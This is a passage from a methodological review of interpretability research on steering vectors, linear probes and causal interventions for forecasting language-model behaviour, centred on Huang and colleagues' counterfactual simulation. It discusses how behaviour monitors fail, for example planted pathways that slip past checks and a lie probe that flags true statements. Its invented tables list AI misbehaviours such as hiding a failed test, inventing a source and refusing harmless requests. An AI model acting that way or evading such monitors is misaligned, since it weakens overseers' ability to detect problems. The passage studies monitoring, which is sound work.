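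How strongly a vector steers a model may also depend more on where researchers use it than on where it came from. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as an appeal to a Stanford professor's opinion. They steered the models toward mentioning the hint in their written reasoning. This worked reliably only in Gemma-3 12B, where the share of responses that mentioned the professor rose by 26 percentage points on the MMLU question set, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA.

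Nguyen and colleagues then applied vectors from one setting in another. Across kinds of hint, a transferred vector's effect had a correlation of 0.87 with the effect of the new setting's own vector, but only 0.11 with its own effect in the original setting. Across question collections, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.22. The 0.87 and 0.97 are inflated because both measurements used the same test items. With separate halves of the items, they fell to 0.41 and 0.75, partly because the samples were smaller. The researchers also chose a layer separately for each setting, which may explain some of the differences between settings. Even so, the strength of a vector's effect in one setting was a poor guide to its strength in another.

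Tan and colleagues found that vectors that worked well with ordinary prompts also tended to work well after the researchers added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, with rank correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. This seems to contradict Nguyen and colleagues' result, but the two may be compatible. Tan and colleagues compared 40 sets of questions, and each set kept the same questions when the prompt changed. Some sets may be easier to steer than others, which would produce the correlation.

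The average effects in the later study also combine changes in both directions. On GPQA with the professor hint, steering led Gemma-3 12B to start mentioning the hint in 22 percent of cases and to stop in 16 percent, which produced the net gain of 6 percentage points. Some of these changes may be accidental, since a small disturbance can change the course of a long piece of reasoning.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, mapped the thresholds more finely. They steered three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters toward 150 concepts, such as using emojis or asking a clarifying question, on the same 50 prompts. They tried up to 45 steering strengths and labeled 1.4 million responses as understeered, successful or oversteered (incoherent). As strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell. Some concepts went from understeered to oversteered within a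 narrow range of strengths, while others had a wide range that worked. The useful strengths also varied between prompts, though less than between concepts.

Fan and colleagues could predict much of this variation. They trained an ensemble of decision trees to predict the label from comparisons of the model's activations with and without steering, at several layers over the first six tokens of the response. For mean-difference steering, the ensemble reached a macro-F1 of about 0.8 on new combinations of prompts and concepts from training, and about 0.72 on new concepts. (Macro-F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of cases found, giving the three labels equal weight.) Predicting the response to steering took information from many places in the network. Since the inputs included steered activations, these results don't show how well the same features would predict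 unsteered behavior.

A small part of a steering vector can strongly affect how well it steers. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) identifies components along which the model's response curves sharply. Steering along these components alone moved 53 to 100 percent of inputs the wrong way, depending on the condition. Removing them typically shortened the original vector by less than 3 percent and barely changed its direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.974. The original and edited vectors may therefore give very similar scores, and so similar forecasts, even if they steer differently.

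A researcher can test whether the effect depends on the input by swapping naturally occurring scores between new inputs and examining the results for each kind of input, not just the average. The fitting data may already contain signs that the effect will be unreliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering is more reliable when the activation difference within each pair of examples agrees closely with the average difference, and when the positive and negative activations are well separated. Nguyen and colleagues found no relation between probe AUROC and steering effect across four kinds of hint, but those AUROCs ranged only from 0.61 to 0.70, too narrow a range for a good test.

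A probe fitted only to questions of medium difficulty would forecast just as badly as m, because s would not vary in the fitting data. If the data also included easy and hard questions, a linear probe could learn m + s and predict every outcome. That probe would forecast better than m, even though the direction for m would still be a cause of flipping.

### When the intervention leaves the natural range

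Adding 2 to m made the model flip on easy questions, which requires m to be above 1.5. In real conversations m is never above 1, so the steering result is correct but doesn't apply to the values that occur there.

Common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found this for mean-difference patching, distributed alignment search (DAS) and a method that rebuilds activations from learned features. Even swapping values between natural activations can have this effect. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 centered at (0, 0), and two inputs produce activations at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of the first activation with the second coordinate of the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from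 its center.

Pushing activations outside their natural range is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues show that even an ordinary mean difference can do this. In their small example network, adding the mean difference between classes A and B to two B inputs makes the network classify both as A. For one of them, the change comes entirely from a hidden unit that is 0 for every natural input.

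In a small synthetic network, they also fitted DAS on one group of classes and tested the swaps on another. The more the swapped activations differed from natural ones during fitting, the less often the swaps worked on the new classes (R² = 0.73). They tested whether interventions transfer, not forecasts, and the network was far simpler than a language model.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tests how to detect the problem in language models. Liu and Chen planted extra pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stay inactive on all the test prompts unless an intervention pushes later activations past their usual limits. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to find out which successful interventions had depended on them.

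An altered activation's distance from natural ones was a poor check for whether an intervention worked through a planted pathway. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", two such distances had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, so the interventions that used a planted pathway tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than the others did. Liu and Chen suggest that small, ordinary-looking changes were enough to trigger the pathways, whereas genuine successes often needed larger changes.

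A better check was to repeat the intervention while keeping each later neuron within its range on natural inputs with the same answer, and measure how much of the decision disappeared. The check had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathways pushed individual neurons out of range. But when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, its AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

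In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions relied on neurons being out of range, even though these interventions included mean-difference steps up to five times the natural gap. The exception was a DAS search in Qwen2.5-7B that excluded the main direction the model uses. About 30 percent of its successes on a grammar task relied on out-of-range neurons. The low rate elsewhere is reassuring only about out-of-range neurons, because the check caught at most 2.6 percent of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed in range. The tasks were also short and had one-word answers.

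The flip example would pass this check. Adding 2 to m on an easy question makes m + s equal 1.5 or 2.5, and hard questions produce both values naturally, so everything after the sum works normally. Researchers should also compare the size of each intervention with the natural spread of the score, and test whether the effect remains when the change is no larger than a typical difference between inputs.

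An unrealistic intervention can't make a correlational probe look better than it is, because the probe is fit only on natural activations. The probe can still fail for other reasons.

### A detector at a verified causal site

A probe can be unreliable even when it reads from a place that causally affects the model's output. Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, trained a detector at such a place in a transformer with 25.7 million parameters. The model reads data about an invented system, which Xun calls a world, and predicts what would happen if someone set one variable to a given value. In confounded worlds, the correlation in the data is misleading, but the model tends to follow it even though a probe can read the causal structure from its activations.

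Xun first replaced whole activations in selected layers at the data tokens with those from a matching run in which the model was not misled. At the best site, this reproduced 89 percent of the change in the model's answers caused by zeroing the data. Only 48 of the 608 worlds were suitable for this test, so the result applies to a small, selected group.

Adding a single direction at the same site worked much worse. Xun fitted a line relating the model's answers to the true causal effects, and used its intercept to measure how strongly the misleading correlation biased the answers. Steering lowered the intercept by 31 percent, from 0.38 to 0.26, still far from the target of 0.08. It also lowered the line's slope by 31 percent, as one would expect if steering mostly shrank all the answers instead of correcting the bias. Showing that a whole set of activations controls a behavior therefore doesn't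 show that every direction within it does.

The detector, a linear classifier on activations from the site, was used to decide when to intervene. It raised no false alarms on the validation data. On new worlds, it flagged none of the 2,400 replies in confounded worlds, where the model needed help, and about 7 percent of the replies in ordinary worlds, where it didn't. The model's answers in the confounded worlds were therefore the same as without the detector.

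The calibration set had only 40 worlds, nine of them positive, so the detector may have learned features peculiar to a few examples. Xun reports alarm rates at fixed cutoffs rather than an AUROC, so the detector's ranking may have been better than these rates suggest. The detector was also a correlational probe, chosen for how well it fitted labels, so its failure doesn't show how a causally validated direction would have done. But using interventions to choose where to read didn't protect the detector from a shift in the inputs.

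## Setting up a fair comparison

To show which kind forecasts better, a test of a causally validated direction against Xun's detector would also have had to give both the same amount of computation and the same choice of layers. Otherwise, an advantage in either could explain a better forecast from the causally validated direction.

### Choosing a direction and using it

A researcher with a flip direction for the Canberra case can read the direction's score before the model's second reply. The researcher can also run further interventions at test time, for instance by swapping the score from the new conversation into ten stored conversations that ended in a hold and using the share that now flip as the forecast. Huang and colleagues use a method of this kind, so their study should be judged by the rules below. But the swap works with any direction, including one chosen only for its accuracy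 as a probe.

Crossing how the researcher chooses a direction with how the researcher uses it gives four forecasts. The AUROCs in this table are invented.

| Direction chosen by | Reading the score | Further interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Intervention effect | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Running interventions at test time adds 0.08 even with the ordinary probe's direction. Choosing the direction by its intervention effect adds 0.01 when the score is simply read and 0.02 when interventions are run. A study that reported only 0.70 for the ordinary probe and 0.80 for the causal method would suggest that causality adds 0.10. The combination that studies most easily leave out is choosing a direction by its intervention effect and then only reading its score. Shafran and Geva's causal probes come close to this, but they measured whether a text contained a concept,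 not what the model would do next.

Ten swaps also require generating ten replies. With the same compute, the researcher could let the model answer the new conversation ten times and count the flips, so the comparison should include that option. Interventions at test time make more sense when the outcome isn't clear from the reply, such as when only an expert can tell whether an answer is right.

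### What must be equal

Both directions need the same fitting examples. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a text classifier for toxicity reached an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labeled examples and 0.904 with about 5,082. A gap of that size between two directions would be weak evidence that one is better if it had ten times as many labels. Interventions make the examples harder to count, because 1,000 conversations yield almost a million base-source pairs. The comparison should match the number of distinct conversations with known outcomes, including those used to measure intervention effects.

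The searches over layers and token positions must also be the same size. Suppose a probe's true AUROC is 0.70 at each of 32 layers, and the validation estimates vary independently around it with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of the 32 estimates will be about 0.76 on average, although no layer is better than any other. If F(v) is the probability that one setting scores at most v, then

P(best of n settings ≤ v) = F(v)ⁿ

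which shrinks as n grows. Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, use this relation to estimate the expected best validation score for each size of search. As *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) explains, a researcher with a small budget may conclude that a small model beats a large one, and reach the opposite conclusion with a larger budget.

Testing the chosen layer on fresh data removes the inflation in its score. *Why2Speak* (2026), for example, selects layers for its probes using only the training folds. But searching more layers still gives a real advantage when some layers are better than others.

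Research on image recognition had a similar problem. Researchers had proposed many training methods meant to work in new domains, some using the same idea of stable relations as Peters and colleagues. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tested each of nine methods with 20 random settings per test domain and repeated the whole study three times. Ordinary training, with no special provision for new domains, did about as well as the best specialized methods. It also beat previously published results, by 85.7 to 84.5 percent on one collection of images, but this is weaker evidence because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier work.

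Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared mean differences with logistic probes in Llama-3.1-8B. For both reading and steering, they used the layers where the mean difference worked best, which they acknowledge is a mild bias. Because this bias favored the mean difference, it can't explain why a logistic probe detected high-stakes conversations better in a new collection (0.774 versus 0.737), but it could explain part of the mean difference's lead in steering.

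Regularization needs the same care, because Sadeghi and Becker's reading scores depended heavily on λ. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses the same cross-validation for its probes and four text baselines. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which predicts the errors of safety classifiers, reports that it tuned the penalty for its probes but gave its text classifier a default penalty weaker than any the probes could use. The text classifier caught at least 21.6 percentage points fewer of the unsafe items that the safety classifiers had missed than the probes did, and better tuning might have narrowed that gap.

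Finally, researchers must not use data on the new behavior before the test, even to choose a layer for either direction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) chose their layer and type of probe by how well probes transferred among five types of truth, such as fictional and ethical truth. Their scores for transfer among those five may therefore be slightly too high. This doesn't affect their tests on other forms of lying, which played no part in the choice.

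Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe a legitimate alternative, which is to hold out each known domain in turn and keep the setting with the best average performance across the held-out domains. For the flip direction, this could mean fitting on three kinds of objection and validating on the fourth.

### Two baselines

A model's output confidence can be used to forecast its behavior without finding an internal direction. Sadeghi and Becker measured this confidence by the entropy of the first answer token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. They used PopQA questions on which the model's main answer was wrong or an abstention. In all three models, their probe was better than entropy at identifying the questions for which one of five further samples was correct. But it was no better than entropy in any model at separating wrong answers the model kept repeating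 from those it gave only occasionally. Without the entropy baseline, they might have credited the probe with finding something the output didn't already show.

The other baseline is a classifier that uses only the text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trains the same kind of classifier as the probe on the same splits, but uses weighted counts of words or short strings of characters instead of activations. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a text-only classifier detected sycophantic replies with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97, only 0.01 to 0.08 below the activation probe. *Why2Speak* also reports only a modest advantage for probes before the model starts its written reasoning, when a forecast would be most useful.

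*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts only a probe's margin over its strongest baseline as evidence of internal information. This margin is also worth measuring on unseen behaviors, because a text classifier that nearly matches a probe on familiar inputs may fail on new ones.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) also controlled how much behavior a forecaster could observe. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. The forecaster was a pair of language models. It received ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one internal tool, and predicted the model's decisions on other inputs.

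When the models had learned to explain their true rule, asking for an explanation worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they had learned to give no explanation or a false one, gradients improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Learned features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Gradients measure how much a small change in each part of the input would change the decision, so they resemble a small intervention. The gain from gradients is some evidence that causal information helps, though only on inputs of the same kind.

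### Counting behaviors, not prompts

Testing whether a method can forecast new behaviors requires a sample of behaviors. With 1,000 prompts for each of five behaviors, a researcher can measure the AUROC on those five precisely, but the AUROC on a sixth may still be different.

The exact sign test counts how many behaviors favor each direction. If neither direction is better in general, each wins on a given behavior with probability 1/2 (leaving out ties). The probability that one of them wins on all n behaviors is then

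p = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ

where the factor of 2 makes the test two-sided. Five wins out of five give p = 0.0625, and six out of six give 0.031. Five behaviors can therefore never reach the usual threshold of 0.05 on this test, however large the differences are. With one loss, it takes nine behaviors, because seven wins out of eight give 0.070 and eight out of nine give 0.039.

The test also assumes that the results are independent. Sadeghi and Becker moved probes and steering directions from one model to another, and the probes kept more of their performance than the steering directions did in 11 of 12 comparisons. A sign test would give p = 0.006, but the 12 comparisons come from only three models and two concepts, so Sadeghi and Becker are right to describe the result as a tendency. Similarly, praising a bad essay and praising a bad poem should hardly count as two separate behaviors.

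The following table is also invented. A researcher uses ten layers and four penalties to fit 40 directions to conversations that end in a flip or a hold, then tests three of them on six unseen behaviors: a probe from a single layer with a default penalty, the direction with the highest validation AUROC of the 40, and the direction with the largest intervention effect.

| Unseen behavior (invented AUROCs) | Default probe | Most accurate of 40 | Largest effect of 40 |
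|---|---|---|---|
| Praising a weak essay | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Accepting a wrong sum | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Hiding a failed test | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Inventing a source | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Dropping a safety warning | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Refusing a harmless request | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The direction with the largest effect outperforms the default probe on all six behaviors (p = 0.031), by an average of 0.077. It outperforms the most accurate of the 40 directions it was chosen from on four of six (p = 0.69), by an average of 0.010. Most of the apparent causal advantage came from trying 40 settings instead of one.

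Matching the number of settings is the right way to learn whether causal evidence helps, but it doesn't match the compute used, because measuring an intervention effect means running the model again for every setting. Someone with a fixed amount of compute should also consider other ways to use it, such as labeling more conversations for the probe.

### Ranking many directions

The table compares two top-scoring directions out of 40, and either may have scored highest by chance. A ranking design uses all 40. For each direction, the researcher records the validation AUROC and the intervention effect on familiar data, with random directions as a control, and then the AUROC on each unseen behavior. The researcher then checks which of the two familiar-data measures ranks the directions more like their AUROC on unseen behaviors does.

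*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) uses this approach for whole networks. It varies seven training settings, such as depth and learning rate, and tests whether a measure ranks the resulting networks by how much worse they do on new data. The score is Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Forty directions form 780 pairs. If intervention effect orders 546 of them correctly and 234 incorrectly, τ is 0.4. The 40 directions come from the same conversations, so they don't provide 40 independent results. The researcher should calculate τ for both measures on each behavior, then count the behaviors on which each measure did better. Comparing directions with similar validation AUROCs can also help show whether intervention effect adds information beyond AUROC.

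The two measures can rank features very differently. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines ten learned features that respond to people's names. Features that responded more selectively to their names tended to have smaller effects when ablated, with a correlation of −0.56. With only ten features, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 9 percent of the time.

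*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested forecasts across 270 small transformers that classify strings of parentheses. On the training data, a model could succeed either by counting the parentheses or by checking that they nest properly. New strings with equal counts but bad nesting revealed which rule each model followed. Models whose attention tracked nesting errors on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on the new ones.

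Yet ablation showed that some components with this attention pattern suppressed the nesting rule, so a researcher who kept only the components that supported the rule would have discarded useful predictors. The effects of ablation on familiar and new strings were also only weakly correlated. These were tiny models on an artificial task, and the forecasts were about which models follow a rule rather than which inputs produce a behavior. Still, the result is direct evidence that a causal filter can remove good predictors.

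Ying and colleagues report that a measure they call Mahalanobis cosine similarity predicts almost perfectly how well a probe transfers from one dataset to another (R² = 0.98). It equals the correlation, on the test data, between that probe's scores and those of a probe fitted to the test dataset. Because computing it requires labeled examples from the test dataset, it can explain a transfer but can't help anyone choose a direction for an unseen behavior.

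### When the AUROC falls below 0.5

An AUROC below 0.5 means that cases with the behavior tend to score lower than cases without it. Ying and colleagues found an example in Llama-3.3-70B. They fitted a probe to conversations in which the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, and they labeled true statements as lies because such statements go against the request. On ordinary statements, where the false ones are the lies, the probe's AUROC was about 0.28. It still separated true statements from false ones, but in reverse, so a monitor using it would tend to flag true statements.

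Reversing the direction's sign would turn an AUROC of 0.28 into 0.72, but knowing to reverse it requires labeled examples of the new behavior. Reversing the sign whenever the AUROC is below 0.5 also makes useless directions look predictive. If a useless direction's AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, always reporting the better sign raises the average to 0.54.

The researcher should therefore fix the sign on the familiar behavior. For a probe, higher scores should mean more of the behavior. For a direction chosen by its intervention effect, the positive sign could be the one that increases the behavior when added, or the one that gives higher scores to conversations with the behavior. These two signs can differ if another cause of the behavior tends to be strong when this direction is weak, so the researcher must choose one before the test. The researcher then includes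 AUROCs below 0.5 in the averages and rankings unchanged.

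## Predicting correct answers on altered inputs

Huang and colleagues compared how well causal and non-causal features predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers a prompt correctly. They fitted each method on familiar prompts, then tested it on more prompts of the same kind and on altered prompts that lead the model to make more mistakes.

### Five tasks and ten alterations

| Task | Familiar version | Alterations |
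|---|---|---|
| Prices | Say whether an item's price lies between two bounds | Lira signs instead of dollar signs; typos and stray punctuation |
| Names | Pick the name that a sentence does not repeat | Names of Chinese poets in Chinese characters; a reworded question |
| Cities | Give a city's country after one example | City and country labels in another language; two examples from the same country |
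| Multiple choice | Answer questions from the MMLU collection | Options called Alfa and Bravo instead of A and B; an extra option that reads "The correct answer is A" |
| Harry Potter | Obey an instruction to pretend not to know the books | Longer passages; a reworded request |

In the last task, the model sees a passage and a question about which book it comes from. The answer counts as correct if the model withholds the title and the author.

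All ten alterations leave the task unchanged. Huang and colleagues looked for alterations that lower the model's accuracy, and built test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Before balancing, the model's error rate on the altered prompts ranged from 4 percent (longer Harry Potter passages) to 45 percent (the extra option). A monitor for the Harry Potter task would therefore raise far more false alarms per real failure in use than on the balanced test set.

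### Counterfactual simulation

The method that did best starts from a simple algorithm for the task. For prices, the algorithm compares the item's price with a lower and an upper bound and answers yes only if the price passes both tests. Huang and colleagues used distributed alignment search on prompts that the model answered correctly to look for the part of the activation that carries the result of each comparison. They found both results at the token for the whole-number part of the item's price, the lower-bound result in layers 8 to 10 and the upper-bound result in layers 11 and 12.

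Suppose a test prompt asks whether an 11-lira item costs between 3 and 8 lira, and the model answers no. To check the upper comparison, a researcher takes a stored prompt that the model answered correctly, such as one asking whether a $6 item costs between $4 and $9. The researcher runs both prompts, copies the part of the activation that holds the upper comparison from the test run into the stored prompt's run, and lets the model finish answering the stored prompt. According to the algorithm, the price now passes the lower bound and fails the upper one, so the answer should change from yes to no.

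The researcher repeats this with k stored prompts and computes

score = (stored prompts that give the expected answer) / k

If nine out of ten change as expected, the score is 0.9 and the researcher predicts that the model answered the test prompt correctly. If the lira sign has kept the model from comparing the prices properly, the copied value may be unclear, and perhaps only five of the ten would change, for a score of 0.5. The researcher checks the lower comparison in the same way.

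Using many stored prompts has a purpose. Write V for the copied value and B for everything else in the activation. The score estimates

P(Y | V) = average over B of P(Y | V, B)

which is the probability of the answer Y given the causal variable alone. A high score means that V leads to the same answer whatever surrounds it, and Huang and colleagues expect answers produced this way to remain correct when the surroundings change.

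The expected answer can come from the test prompt or from the model's reply. Working out the comparison from the prompt means solving part of the task, and in the price task, anyone who can do that can check the model's answer directly. Using the reply avoids this work, but the method can then miss mistakes the model makes consistently. If the model computes that 11 is less than 8 and represents that result clearly, the copied value will reproduce the wrong answer and earn a high score. Using the reply also requires the model to have answered already, whereas a probe on the prompt can make its forecast before the model writes anything.

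### Value probing and the baselines

Value probing avoids the repeated runs. It fits a linear classifier to distinguish the possible values of the causal variable, such as a price above or below the upper bound, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. For a new prompt, the score is the probability of the likeliest value:

score = max over values v of P(v | activation)

If the classifier gives "below" a probability of 0.98, the forecast is a correct answer. A probability of 0.55 suggests that the model hasn't resolved the comparison, so an error is more likely. Huang and colleagues hoped that the score would also be low for activations unlike any in the fitting data. But a linear classifier with two values can give such activations a high score, because its confidence increases with distance from the boundary, even far from the activations that familiar prompts produce.

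One baseline for the two methods was output confidence, measured as the average log probability of either the first tokens of the reply or the tokens that state the answer. Each version used two temperatures, which control how evenly the model spreads probability over tokens. The other baselines were linear probes trained on right and wrong answers. One used the last token of the prompt, a common default, and another used background information that plays no part in the algorithm. The same kind of probe was also trained at the location of the causal variable.

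### Results on familiar and altered inputs

These are average AUROCs over the five tasks and the ten alterations.

| Method | Familiar inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in first tokens | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe on background information | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Probe at last prompt token | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Probe at causal location | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Value probing | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.90 | 0.86 |

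On familiar inputs, counterfactual simulation performed about as well as the best probes. On altered inputs, it had the highest AUROC in eight of the ten settings. The exceptions were the renamed multiple-choice options, where it scored 0.77 and two probes scored 0.78, and the longer Harry Potter passages, where it scored 0.86 and confidence in the answer tokens scored 0.93. However, that confidence measure was unreliable, falling to 0.49 when the request was reworded instead.

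Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84 percent over prior baselines. This appears to mean about 14 AUROC points over one baseline, since it almost exactly matches the difference between 0.862 for counterfactual simulation and 0.723 for confidence in the first tokens. A stricter comparison uses the best baseline in each setting, which averages 0.798 and leaves a lead of 0.064. A practitioner could reasonably expect a larger gain than this, because choosing the best baseline for each setting requires labeled answers to the altered prompts, which nobody would have in advance.

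Four of counterfactual simulation's eight leads over the best baseline were 0.04 or less. For typos and for the reworded Harry Potter request, the lead was smaller than the standard deviation across the three random data splits. The ten settings come from only five tasks. Counterfactual simulation beat every baseline on all five when scores were averaged over each task's two alterations, which gives p = 0.0625 on a sign test. All the results on altered inputs come from one model.

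Counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence measures depended on how much the alteration lowered the model's accuracy. In a further test on the city task, both examples came from one country and the question was about a city in another. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell only from 90 to 89 percent, and the best confidence measure and counterfactual simulation both scored 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72 percent, and the best confidence measure dropped to 0.74 while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93. The five countries in between followed roughly the same trend. The test included no probes, so it doesn't show how non-causal features inside the model would have done under larger shifts.

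### Where to read and how to read it

Counterfactual simulation differs from an ordinary probe in both location and method. The probe at the causal location helps separate the effects of these two differences, because it is trained the same way as the probe at the last prompt token and differs from it only in location.

| Altered inputs | Probe, last prompt token | Probe, causal location | Counterfactual simulation |
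|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: lira sign | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Prices: typos | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Names: Chinese names | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Names: reworded question | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Cities: other language | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Cities: same-country examples | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice: renamed options | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Multiple choice: extra option | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
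| Harry Potter: longer passages | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Harry Potter: reworded request | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Moving the probe to the causal location raises its average AUROC by 0.07. The whole gain comes from the tasks on prices, names and cities, where AUROC rises by an average of 0.11. In the other two tasks, the causal variable is the position of the chosen option or the decision to refuse. The model represents both at the last token of the prompt, so the two probes read the same location and these tasks can't show whether a causal location helps.

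The name task accounts for nearly two thirds of the total gain. On that task, the causal location already had a higher AUROC on familiar inputs (0.91 versus 0.82), so a researcher could have chosen it by decoding accuracy alone.

The price and city tasks are more informative. The two probes had the same AUROC on familiar inputs (0.955 for prices and 0.895 for cities), so there was no reason to prefer either location based on decoding accuracy. On altered inputs, the probe at the causal location did better in all four settings, by 0.02 to 0.10. This is the best evidence in the study that a causal test provides information that decoding accuracy doesn't, although it comes from two tasks.

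Huang and colleagues also searched several token positions and layers for the causal variable but fixed the token position for the baseline. They describe the best layers as those with the highest AUROC, so the choice depended partly on forecasting accuracy on familiar data. The wider search matters less for prices and cities, where it gave the causal location no lead on familiar inputs. In an exception to the general pattern, the probe on background information scored 0.75 on the reworded name question, while the probe at the causal location scored 0.67.

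Counterfactual simulation adds another 0.08 to the average, bringing it to 0.86. Much of this gain comes from extracting the answer from the reply, for example by finding the "yes" or "no" in a long discussion of prices, which requires knowing in advance what an answer looks like. A version that uses only the probabilities of the first tokens averages 0.81, which is 0.03 above the probe at the same location.

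Even at the causal location, the probe's weights are learned from labels. Its results therefore support using interventions to decide where to read, but they don't show that a causally validated direction beats a probe's direction at the same location. Value probing comes closer to testing this, because it uses only the causal variable and never learns from wrong answers. Its AUROC fell by only 0.03 from familiar to altered inputs, compared with 0.12 for the probe at the causal location, but the probe still had the higher AUROC on altered inputs. Nastl and Hardt found something similar in tables of data about people, where restricting predictors to causes reduced accuracy too much for them to come out ahead.

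In some tasks, the causal variables were subspaces with more than one dimension. Huang and colleagues tried different sizes and used as many as 256 dimensions. A single score from such a subspace would leave out most of what the method copies.

### Strong effects with weak forecasts

For the name and city tasks, Huang and colleagues also compared many locations and subspace sizes. For each combination, they measured interchange accuracy (the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts) and the AUROC for forecasting correct answers. On familiar inputs, subspaces with higher interchange accuracy, and therefore stronger causal evidence, generally gave better forecasts.

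The relation disappeared as interchange accuracy approached 1. Some representations in early layers had strong causal effects but only weakly predicted correctness on altered inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. In the name task, the model might identify the repeated name on every prompt and make its mistakes later. The variable would then be another cause that hardly varies, since it would be equally clear before right and wrong answers.

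This suggests that when two locations have similar interchange accuracy, the better choice is the one with the higher AUROC on familiar data. Huang and colleagues propose this as an extra criterion for judging whether researchers have found a useful mechanism. High interchange accuracy is then a reason to consider a location but not enough to select it.

### What the method requires

Counterfactual simulation needs a proposed algorithm for the task. Researchers already had one for the price and name tasks, which include the settings with the largest gains over the baselines. For multiple choice, Huang and colleagues had an algorithm only for the format the questions share, in which the model settles on the position of an option and then names it. It doesn't cover how the model solves a question in law or algebra. On familiar multiple-choice questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785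 and plain confidence scored 0.810. Counterfactual simulation still beat every baseline when the prompt contained the extra option, perhaps because that option interferes with the choice of position, which the algorithm describes.

Finding the causal variable requires only examples that the model answered correctly, which is useful when errors are rare. Huang and colleagues trained on 10,000 pairs of prompts drawn from 1,024 correct answers. However, they selected the layer by AUROC, which also requires some wrong answers.

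The method requires a lot of computation. With K stored prompts and replies of N tokens, it takes N × K forward passes through the model. Replies in the price task used up to 98 tokens, so ten stored prompts would take up to 980 passes, compared with at most one for a probe that reads the prompt. Huang and colleagues left a 70-billion-parameter model out of this part of their work because of the computation required. Their baselines did not include sampling several replies and measuring how often they agree, which requires no algorithm.

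Intervening on familiar inputs can also fail to show what a variable represents. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a neuron that makes a model use the masculine article "el" when it translates a sentence into Spanish. If every doctor in the training examples is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron may respond to either gender or profession. Changing the neuron changes the article in either case. Only new sentences that separate the two properties, such as one about a man who is not a doctor, can show which one the neuron responds to.

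Huang and colleagues mostly avoid this difficulty because they alter only features of the input that the task's algorithm ignores. Their study therefore supports a claim about known tasks in unfamiliar form. None of its ten settings resembles using a direction found in trivia conversations to forecast that the model will hide a failed software test. That behavior would have a different algorithm, or none that anyone has written down.

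### Forecasts from attention patterns

Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024), however, found in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* that patterns they had only observed could predict how small transformers would generalize. They had trained the transformers to classify strings of parentheses under an ambiguous rule. They argued against treating intervention as the only basis for explaining behavior. Li and colleagues extended this work in the study of 270 models described earlier, forecasting whether a model would follow the nesting rule or the counting rule.

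The predictive attention heads track positions where more parentheses have closed than opened, which proper nesting forbids. One kind of head always attends more to the forbidden positions. The other attends to them only if the string also ends at a forbidden position, and otherwise attends to the permitted ones. The presence of either kind correlated with following the nesting rule. But when Li and colleagues forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, models with the first kind followed the rule less often, while models with the second kind followed it more often. Of the models with heads that tracked nesting on familiar strings, 81 percent had only the second kind.

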